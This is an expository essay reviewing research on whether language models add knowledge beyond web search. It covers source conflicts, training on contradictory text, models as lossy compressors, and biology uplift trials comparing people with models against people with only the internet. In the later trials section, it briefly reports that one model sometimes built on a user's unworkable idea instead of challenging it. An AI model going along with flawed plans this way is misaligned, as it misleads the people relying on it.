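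The searcher would need 15 independent sources for each fact, instead of five, to raise the accuracy of a majority vote from 84% to 95%. Judging them all would take ten hours at two minutes a source, or less if the same sources covered several of the facts. For many questions, 15 independent sources don't exist. Skill at judging sources saves much of this work, because someone who can recognise a source that is right 95% of the time needs only that one source to get the same accuracy.

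Conflicts between sources are hard to resolve on yes-or-no questions, because all the wrong sources give the same answer. If the question is about a date or a quantity, sources that make independent mistakes will usually disagree, so two pages that give the same unusual figure are probably right, unless one copied the other.

The use premise is therefore reasonable for a single undisputed fact. It fails when a task depends on many facts that sources disagree on, and it fails sooner for people new to the subject.

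### What training does with contradictory documents

Training exposes a model to far more documents than a person could compare. Suppose 70% of the documents that mention an event give one date and 30% give another. If the model assigns probability p to the first date and the rest to the second, its average loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 0.7. If the software then picks the most probable answer, the model will give the majority date every time. In effect, the answer depends on how many documents give each date, and copies count too, although developers try to remove exact duplicates. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that this process typically takes no direct account of where a document came from or when it was written.

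Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training does more than teach a model how often each answer appears. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets and followed a consistent false rule in others. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to that solution and all the possible wrong ones. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

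A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when trained with random errors, so training had filtered out some of the mistakes. When trained with a consistent false rule, it scored 49%, which Krestnikov treats as no preference. Models with up to 3 billion parameters scored about 55–57% with random errors and 50% with the false rule. When solving problems, the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors got 53% right, compared with 36% for those trained with the false rule. Random errors are like independent sources that disagree with each other, while a consistent false rule is like a mistake that every source copies.

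When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, models favoured the false solution in 90% of cases. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version after finding that the usual measure exaggerated the preference for correct answers, and he makes no claims about commercial models. But the results suggest that a model trained on many accounts may not always be more accurate than any one of them, because it may avoid scattered errors and still repeat a popular misconception.

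Models can also learn to give some kinds of document more weight. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, further trained a Llama 2 model on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. When one version was written in newspaper style and the other in novel style, the model gave the newspaper version's facts a higher probability in 64% of tests. It favoured correctly spelled biographies over misspelled ones in about 60%.

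Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features of a document go with agreement with other documents. To test this, they invented two sets of newspapers and arranged for other documents to support one set more often. The model then favoured that set on new facts, for which it had no other evidence. In an earlier experiment, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached random strings of characters to useful documents, and models later learned more from new text with the same strings (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2023). This is a crude form of source evaluation, and it requires no effort from the user. But agreement with other documents is a good guide only if those documents are mostly right, and formal writing is easy to imitate.

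More training does not reliably solve the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models by showing them claims that were obviously true or false, then asking about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training continued, the models switched back and forth between following what was true and what merely sounded true.

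### Which of several documents a model follows

A model with a search tool must also handle conflicts between the pages it retrieves. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation, such as someone's nationality. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not use stored knowledge to choose between the tables. The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how this changed the probability of each answer.

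All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A careful reader might use roughly the same cues when nothing else is available.

The researchers then showed the models a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once. All 13 models now favoured the social media user, although the second copy came from the same person and added no evidence. When the researchers instead listed two different users above a single table, the models still favoured the government agency. Repeating the text changed the answer, but increasing the number of people who supported it did not. In the five-source example, the copying that keeps the majority's reliability at 70% would mislead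 a model with this weakness.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training worked better on the one small model tested, reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79% while preserving most of the model's original preferences among sources.

People have a similar weakness, and rate a statement as more accurate if they have heard it even once before. Schuster and colleagues did not test people on the same tables, so their results don't show whether models or people are more affected. The models they tested were also much weaker than today's best models and had to answer without step-by-step reasoning. A current search agent could notice that two pages have identical wording and look for the original, as a fact-checker would.

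Schuster and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models favour passages that closely match the question, agree with the models' stored knowledge, or were written by a language model. A close match is a poor guide to accuracy because a false page may match the question better than a true one if the question uses the false page's words. "Engineered famine" was a poor search term for the same reason.

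### Answers that hide disagreement

Model-written summaries in search results have spread quickly. For *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), researchers ran 24,000 queries from 243 countries and territories. Between 2024 and 2025, Google's summaries, called AI Overviews, spread from 7 of these places to 229. The share of COVID-19 queries that received an AI answer rose from 1% to over 66%. Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *Navigating the Shift* that AI services and Google Search draw on significantly different sets of websites, so the summaries do not simply condense the results listed below them.

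A single answer saves the reader the work of comparing pages, but it can also hide disagreement between them. Suppose three of the top ten results contradict the other seven. A reader who opens three of the ten at random has a 71% chance of seeing at least one of the dissenting pages, but one who reads only a one-sentence answer based on the majority won't learn of the disagreement unless the model mentions it.

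Models often fail to signal that the evidence is inadequate. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which was the right choice because nothing in the two unattributed tables showed which was correct. Seven of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 3%, and only one gave it a probability above 50%.

Conflicts within a model's stored knowledge are even harder to see, because there are no pages to compare. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that a model can store contradictory facts and give different answers depending on the question's wording. A user could discover such a conflict by rewording the question and asking again, but has little reason to do so if the first answer sounds confident.

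A list of search results only partly protects users from being misled. In a data void the results all agree, and people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments often drew the wrong conclusion from what they found. A model could improve on both a list and a bare answer by setting out the competing claims, linking to the original source of each and explaining why one is more credible. The user would still have to read the explanation, but would not need to know beforehand that the claims conflicted.

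## Language models as lossy compressions of text

The fidelity premise is that a model's stored knowledge is no better than the text it learned from. The intuitive argument for it is that a copy can't normally contain more than its original, and even the largest models are much smaller than their training text. But models don't copy text the way a hard disk does, so to test the premise we need to know which parts of the text survive training and what a model can do with them.

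### Why predicting text is the same as compressing it

A lossless compressor, such as the zip format, shrinks a file in a way that lets software rebuild it exactly. It gives short codes to likely content and longer codes to unlikely content. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that the ideal code for something with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. A language model supplies these probabilities for text, so the number of bits needed to encode a text is about

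bits = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

This is the training loss L(θ) with logarithms to base 2, so anything that improves a model's predictions also makes it a better compressor.

Arithmetic coding turns the model's predictions into a code. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 1/2 as the first word of a text, and "cat" a probability of 1/4 after "the". The encoder starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower half, from 0 to 1/2, to "the". It then assigns the lowest quarter of that range, from 0 to 1/8, to "the cat". The binary fractions that begin with 000 are exactly the numbers in this range, so the code for "the cat" is 000, which is three bits, one for "the" and two for "cat". A decoder with the same model can divide the range in the same way and recover the words.

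Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, compressed the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The standard program gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its size, and Meta's Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%. But decoding the Llama 2 version requires the model, which takes up 14 gigabytes. Counting the model, the compressed text was 14 times as large as the original.

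The text came back exactly because the code specified every word, including those to which the model gave a low probability. People who ask a chatbot a question have the model but not the code. The model alone is lossy because it produces likely words, which may or may not match the original text.

A good compression rate does not prove that a model remembers a text. Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed photographs and recorded speech more than the specialised formats PNG and FLAC did. It must have done much of this by finding patterns in the data it was compressing.

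### The blurry JPEG

The best-known account of models as lossy compressors is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), a New Yorker essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. It begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. A floor plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the photocopy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier had classed the labels as similar and stored only one of them. People would have known not to trust a smudged copy, but these numbers were easy to read.

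Chiang then imagines that you are about to lose the internet forever and must compress the web to 1% of its size. Your copy would keep the gist of the text but not the wording, and could answer questions in fluent prose. He regards hallucinations as compression artefacts, like the false room sizes. He ends by asking how much use a blurry copy is "when you still have the original", which restates the fidelity premise as a question.

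Chiang also describes a kind of compression that would add something to the original text. The best way to compress a file of a million sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which could solve sums that were never in the file. He doubted that models had done anything similar, because GPT-3 got only about 10% of five-digit sums right. That was reasonable evidence about GPT-3, but models that solve open problems in mathematics have clearly learned methods as well as examples.

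Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post, objects that a JPEG tries to recreate one particular picture. A model asked to explain a topic can succeed by writing any of a large number of good explanations. The post expresses this with an approximate formula:

K(x) ≈ |p| + log₂ m

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces a text x, |p| is the length of a program that describes a set of m suitable texts, and log₂ m is the number of bits needed to pick x out of the set. An ideal model would keep p and discard the bits that pick out x. If x explains why prices rise, the reader loses nothing, because another text from the set would do as well, but if x lists room sizes, the discarded bits may include the sizes. A commenter defended Chiang by arguing that "original" meant the knowledge in the text, not its exact words.

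*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) tests a formal version of the idea on open models. It estimates how much information a model's internal representation of a text holds about the words already read and about the words to come. An ideal lossy compressor would keep only the information that helps with prediction. During training, models first took in more information and then lost some of what did not help them predict. Models closer to the ideal tended to do better on standard tests. Most of the estimates cover one token at a time, so they don't show which facts a model keeps.

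### How many bits a parameter can hold

To measure how many facts fit into a model, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people for *Physics of Language Models*, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, degree subjects and employers. Because the details were random, a model couldn't predict them from anything else it had learned. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, and specifying one of the 263 possible employers takes about 8 bits.

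Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on these biographies from scratch, then used the models' accuracy to calculate the least information each must have stored. With enough training, this minimum was consistently about 2 bits per parameter, so a birth date took up the equivalent of eight parameters. They counted knowledge that a model could use to answer questions, not just sentences it could repeat.

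A model reached this density only after training on each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, it stored only 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Starting every useful passage with a marker, much like the name of a reliable website, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

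In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token took log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to specify and a string took 704. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so if a trained model can encode one in 100 bits, it must have memorised the other 604. They trained models on more and more strings until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

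Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text. The models memorised details of individual passages until their capacity was full. After that, they stored less about each passage and became better at predicting text they had not been trained on. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns.

Three papers provide newer figures. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train to adjust an existing model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had small models memorise random labels. In *Octen-WebGR* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to recall which of 201 million web pages people want for a given query.

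| Source | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---:|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in an adapter | at least 2.0 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, 100 exposures | 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | about 0.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Queries and web pages, mostly few exposures | 0.66 |

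The lowest figure probably reflects too little training rather than the model's maximum capacity. When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller model on each query-page pair twice, it stored 0.19 bits per parameter. After 16 exposures it stored 0.69, with no sign of a limit.

### Sixty terabytes into 250 gigabytes

Developers now train large models on 15 trillion tokens or more. A token of English text is about four characters long, and a character usually takes up one byte. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters compares with its training text as follows:

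- Text: 15 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes
- Model: 10¹² parameters × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹² bits = 250 gigabytes
- Ratio: 60,000 / 250 = 240 to 1

This is more than twice the compression in Chiang's thought experiment. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 450 gigabytes, and the ratio would be about 133 to 1. (Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at only about 7 terabytes, but that would be less than half a byte per token.)

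The ratio overstates the loss because most of those 60 terabytes are predictable. If the collection compressed as well as Wikipedia did with Llama 2, it would take up about 5.3 terabytes, only 21 times the model's capacity. Many documents also state the same facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model with a trillion parameters could hold over 140 times as much.

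A model that size should therefore have room for every fact in an encyclopedia. When it doesn't know one, it more likely saw the fact too rarely, or too long before training ended. In experiments with web pages, Xu and colleagues found that how much a model retained about a page depended on how much training came afterwards, because each later update can disturb what the model has already learned. After they accounted for this, raising the number of pages from 8 million to 32 million caused no measurable loss in the part of the task they could compare fairly. Larger models did better mainly because they learned more from each exposure.

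### What is lost first

Language models lose rare facts first. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) studied small models whose training data is public. For thousands of questions, it counted how many of the 97 million training documents gave the answer. The models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents gave the answer as when five or fewer did. One of these models got only about 1% of questions right when the study found no document with the answer. The smallest models, with about half a billion parameters, answered almost no questions correctly, however common the fact.

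In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) measured the same decline in much larger models. The test has 1,311 questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the year in which an obscure museum opened. Li sorted them into seven levels according to how large a model had to be to answer them. With no access to documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 82.6% across the levels and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 80.5%. At the hardest level, the best models scored only about 22–28%, and some of those answers were lucky guesses. Many questions at that level asked about computer scientists whose work other researchers had cited only 10 to 50 times.

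Li gave each level equal weight, but there are far more obscure facts than famous ones, so an average of 80% does not mean that a model knows 80% of all facts.

Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. Newer models did not store significantly more knowledge than older ones of the same size, although developers have become much better at fitting reasoning ability into small models. Li argues that this is because reasoning can be compressed into general methods, whereas a fact like the year a museum opened has to be stored. If Li is right, Altman's very small model with superhuman reasoning would have to look up almost every obscure fact.

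Questions that also require expert reasoning are harder still. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 899 questions from 261 disciplines, each with ten possible answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 53%, and web search raised the scores of five models by only 1.5 to 5.2 points. These scores are a poor measure of expert knowledge in general, because Jin and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five leading models had got wrong.

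Models also lose exact wording early, except from famous books and other much-copied texts, and they lose information about where to find things early too. Xu and colleagues asked leading models to name the web page people wanted when they typed a query. GPT-6 Astra put the right address first for 37.5% of searches and Claude Opus 5.5 for 36.8%, and each named the right website for about 52%. Popular searches counted for more in these percentages. On queries that did not appear in the earlier click records, GPT-6 Astra got only 8.4% right.

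The 4-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained on web addresses got 59.8% of the same searches right. Leading models are much larger, so they probably have room for more addresses but get little training in recalling them. Finding a popular page is also easier than identifying which page a particular fact came from, so these scores may overstate how well the models can name their own sources.

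Compression can damage a model's knowledge before its fluency. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that after developers drastically reduce the precision of a small model's parameters, the model can still write rare words that it can no longer define. A reader who sees a technical term in a plausible sentence might reasonably assume that the model can define it. The photocopier's output was misleading in the same way, because the number it printed in the wrong room was clear.

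### Stored facts that ordinary tests miss

A model can retain a fact and still be marked wrong on it. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, point out that many tests accept only one wording. One model got no credit for answering that the Washington Square Arch is made of "marble" because the expected answer was "Tuckahoe marble".

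A software change that let Llama 3.1 70B answer only with names from a list of candidates raised its score on general knowledge questions from 32.3% to 46.0%, without changing its parameters. Some of the gain came from accepting correct answers that the usual scoring rejects. But the list also ruled out many wrong answers, as in a multiple-choice test, so 46% may overstate what the model could produce unaided.

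Test scores can also understate what a cautious model knows. On Li's test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and the later Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Opus 4.8 declined to answer far more often, and refusals earned no marks. When Li deducted marks for wrong answers, the ranking of the Opus models largely reversed.

Some models also recall more when they reason in writing before they answer. Li compared 30 models with and without this step. It helped 18, and one gained 17 points, but the average gain was only 2.3. Written reasoning made no difference on the most obscure questions. It may help a model find a fact it has stored, but it can't supply one the model never learned.

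### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model, like a zip file, gives back only what someone put into it. They further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements that gave the distance between "City 50337" and various real cities but never identified City 50337. The trained models could often say that City 50337 was Paris, and could answer questions about its food or its country. They received no distances with the question and wrote out no reasoning, so they must have worked out the city's identity during training or while producing the answer.

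In another experiment, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function, and the models could then write down its definition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both were unreliable, especially when the hidden pattern was complicated. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Tell me about yourself*. After training on examples of risky financial choices, a model described itself as willing to take risks, although the new training data contained no such description.

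A blurry picture couldn't produce these results, but they fit the idea of compression well. A model that already stores Paris's location can predict every distance from the single fact that City 50337 is Paris. As in Chiang's calculator example, though on a smaller scale, storing that fact takes far fewer bits than storing each distance separately.

So the fidelity premise is false if it means that a model can contain only what its sources state. But the experiments made the task easy in some ways. Every training document concerned the same hidden fact, and the researchers asked about it directly. To help someone make a discovery like Swanson's, a model would need to connect documents about different things, and the person might not know what to ask.

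### Facts learned in one direction and questions with two steps

Models also fail to draw some conclusions that look trivial. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described the best-known example in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained models on sentences about fictional people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could answer questions about what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to output his name than a random one.

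GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. Part of this gap could arise because people write about celebrities far more often than about their parents, but that can't explain the basic effect, which also appeared with the fictional sentences.

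This happens because training on a sentence that begins "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of" teaches a model to predict the title that follows, but doesn't teach it to predict "Uriah Hawthorne" from the title. A search engine doesn't have this problem, because its index lists the page under both the name and the title. A model that has the sentence in its context doesn't have the problem either. In this case, the stored copy is worse than its source even though the model has learned the fact.

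Questions that combine two stored facts cause a different problem. Suppose one document says that Ana is married to Ben and another says that Ben was born in Lima. To say where Ana's husband was born, a model has to recall the first fact and use it to find the second. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts like these, with each fact in a separate document. The models could answer such questions if they wrote out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

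Newer models are much better at this with facts about the real world. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, he reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions correctly without written reasoning, compared with about 10% for GPT-4.

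Today's models can usually reason in writing, so this weakness matters less when a user's question makes the steps clear. It matters more when the user doesn't ask about the relevant rule. The landlord who wants a letter requesting a deposit benefits only if the model connects the letter with the rule about protection schemes. Written reasoning can help with this, but only if the rule comes up in it.

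### When a lossy copy beats its source

Lossy compression can improve accuracy by discarding errors. Suppose 100 documents give the year of an event. Eighty are right, and the other 20 contain unrelated errors, each a random year out of about 1,000. Storing the correct year takes about 10 bits. Storing the errors as well would take about 200 more, plus a record of which document contains which error. A model with limited capacity, or one that encountered each error only once in training, will tend to keep the correct year and lose the rest. It can then be right almost every time, whereas someone who opens one of the documents at random has an 80% chance of finding the right year.

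If the 20 wrong documents all repeated the same error, a model could store it in as little space as the truth, which helps to explain Krestnikov's results. Even a model that is more accurate than a typical web page is less likely to be more accurate than the page a professional fact-checker would choose.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared a model's stored copy of a set of documents with the documents themselves. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, write paraphrases, questions, timelines and other study materials about the documents. They then trained the model on these materials and tested it without the documents. For comparison, they gave the original model the relevant document along with each question.

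| | Obscure questions from Wikipedia | Questions on company financial reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small model, trained on the documents repeatedly | 16% | 10% |
| Small model, trained on its own study materials | 66% | 27% |
| Small model, with the document | 66% | 44% |
| Larger model, with the document | 91% | 57% |

The stored copy was as good as having the source on the Wikipedia questions, but much worse on the financial reports, where many questions required calculation or reasoning. The larger model got more out of the documents than the small model could, so the stored copy matched only what the small model could get from the source. Making the stored copy also took about 4 billion words of study materials.

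Lin and colleagues then trained a model of the same size on a trillion tokens of such materials, covering all of Wikipedia. It answered factual questions better than Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 50 times as many parameters. Chiang had written that the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply once models produced text as good as the text they learned from. This result only partly meets his test, because the model that wrote the materials worked from the Wikipedia articles rather than from its stored knowledge.

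A model's stored copy of text is most likely to be more useful than a web page when many people have written about the subject independently and the user wants an explanation rather than a quotation. It can also be more useful when the answer follows from many documents but appears in none of them. The original text is better for details such as a clause in a lease, last year's sales figures or the opening date of an obscure museum. A model may answer both kinds of question in the same confident prose, so a user who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell a stored detail from one the model has filled in.

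## Written biology tasks: people with a model against people with the internet

A closed-book test measures what a model has stored, but not whether that knowledge would help someone who can already search the web. Uplift trials test this more directly, and researchers have run several in biology because of the dispute over weapons. Most score written work, such as answers to questions or plans for a laboratory task. A good plan may still fail in practice, but written work is a reasonable test of the sceptic's argument, which is about information.

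### Two trials without a significant gain

In the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to act as attackers and write a plan. Each of the four scenarios had one team with only the internet and two teams that also had one of two language models current in mid-2023. Each person could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Nobody could use printed books, so the comparison was with the web alone.

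Four experts scored each plan's biology and four others scored its practicality, both from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, √(biology × practicality), so a high score on one could not fully make up for a low score on the other. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64).

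The trial had only four internet-only teams, so it could have missed a moderate gain. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect of about −1.2 to +0.8 points. Mouton and colleagues thought a team's membership probably affected its score much more than access to a model did.

The participants' comments partly explain the result. One model refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching. One team said this model saved time but "doesn't seem to have anything that's not in the literature". The other model answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought the checking might cancel out any benefit.

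Three further teams, all with a model, worked on one of the scenarios. Two had little experience of biology or of language models, and their plans came last and third from last out of 15. The third team knew a lot about models but little about biology, and it scored highest, at 5.24, though fewer experts judged its plan and they skipped a discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Its biology score came mainly from reading scientific papers carefully during the exercise, not from the model. This supports the sceptic, at least for people who are good at research and for the models of 2023.

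OpenAI's study tested 50 biologists and 50 students, who all worked alone. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each person wrote answers to five research tasks in a session of up to five hours, and each task took about 20 to 30 minutes. An outside expert scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the scores.

GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant. People with the model were no faster and found the tasks no easier. The biologists may have gained more because their version of GPT-4 answered questions that the students' version could refuse, not because of their expertise.

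Walsh (2024) reports that critics objected to a correction in OpenAI's analysis that changed which results counted as significant. When researchers test many outcomes, they use such corrections to avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones, but a correction also makes a real gain harder to confirm. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects.

### Larger gains in 2025

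In Anthropic's planning trials, people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic hired 8 to 10 people per group through two contracting companies, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports that people with its Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. The institute compared seven developers in mid-2025 and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

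The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute also describes a large gain when non-experts wrote instructions for a laboratory task. Their odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio is not a ratio of success rates. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 34% of the model group did. If 50% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean that about 82% of the model group did.

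### Novices on eight sets of problems

In the most detailed of these trials, Scale AI and SecureBio gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology tests (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, February 2026). Ten novices, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the shorter questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Each usually did one long task, either with models or without.

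Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the short questions to 13 hours for the longest task. People in the internet-only condition used a version of Google Search without AI answers. People in the model condition could use several leading models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, as well as the Gemini Deep Research agent.

Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio too. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The gain varied greatly between tasks:

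| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A programming task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long virology task, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 41.3% against 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but 25.3% against 32.5% on a test of molecular biology. The experts could use the internet but not language models. They had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the comparison favours the novices.

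Participants recorded their best answer every half hour. On most tests, scores rose over time among people with models but stayed largely flat among people with only the internet. The forum commenter who expected a few hours of googling to replace a model had assumed some background knowledge, which these novices lacked. However, most of those answering the written questions were paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, and someone with a pressing need might have searched harder.

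Standalone models often did better than the people using them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, about twice as much as novices with models. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, but a novice may not be able to recognise the right answer. Participants who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Both groups were overconfident. When people were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

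The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best standalone model scored 21.1%. A few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for this test early.

### Biologists with doctorates

A model might help novices simply because they know so little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners, reports a trial with biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write complete instructions for a difficult virology task. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

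| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview by itself | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better instructions than a control group of six people who had only the internet, although the control group's members had doctorates in biology and two full working days to search. Other scientists had already published the procedure, so the coverage premise held for this task.

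No participant succeeded, even with the model's help. The best set of instructions had two critical failures, and all but two of the participants' sets had at least four. Anthropic had set its threshold for a notable result at an average below 1.8 critical failures. The model alone did about as well as the biologists who used it, so their training seems to have added little on this task.

In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to develop more open-ended plans. Outside graders found technical gaps in even the best plans and judged the results similar to those from earlier models. The model sometimes built on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. This trial had no internet-only group, but it suggests that models help less when the answer isn't already in the literature.

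### Ratings against textbooks and a simple web search

Anthropic also asked over a dozen experts to test Mythos Preview and rate how much it would add to what a person could otherwise do. The scale ran from 0 to 4:

- **0:** "No useful info beyond textbooks/simple web search"
- **1:** a basic synthesis of published work, like that of a junior specialist
- **2:** specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields
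- **3:** guidance comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist
- **4:** rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert

The model's median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. According to Anthropic, experts consistently noted that the model could synthesize literature from several fields in a single session, work that would otherwise take weeks, but found that it did not consistently produce ideas that went beyond the published literature.

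These judgements are consistent if the information was available but slow to gather. They support the coverage premise and count against the use premise, because weeks of expert work is a substantial effort. They are weaker evidence than a controlled trial because nobody timed the same experts doing the search themselves. A "simple web search" is also a low standard, so a rating of 2 doesn't show that the model adds much to a thorough search.

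Several reviewers independently concluded that the model helped most where its user knew least. We would expect this if broad stored knowledge is useful, because even an expert knows little about most neighbouring fields. But one reviewer warned that people may also find a model more impressive outside their own field because they can't recognise its errors there.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, describes biology trials without an internet-only group. In one, six biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and three included a generalist. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

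Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six pairs were equally good, the top two would both be generalists one time in five by chance. Every pair had the model, so the trial can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

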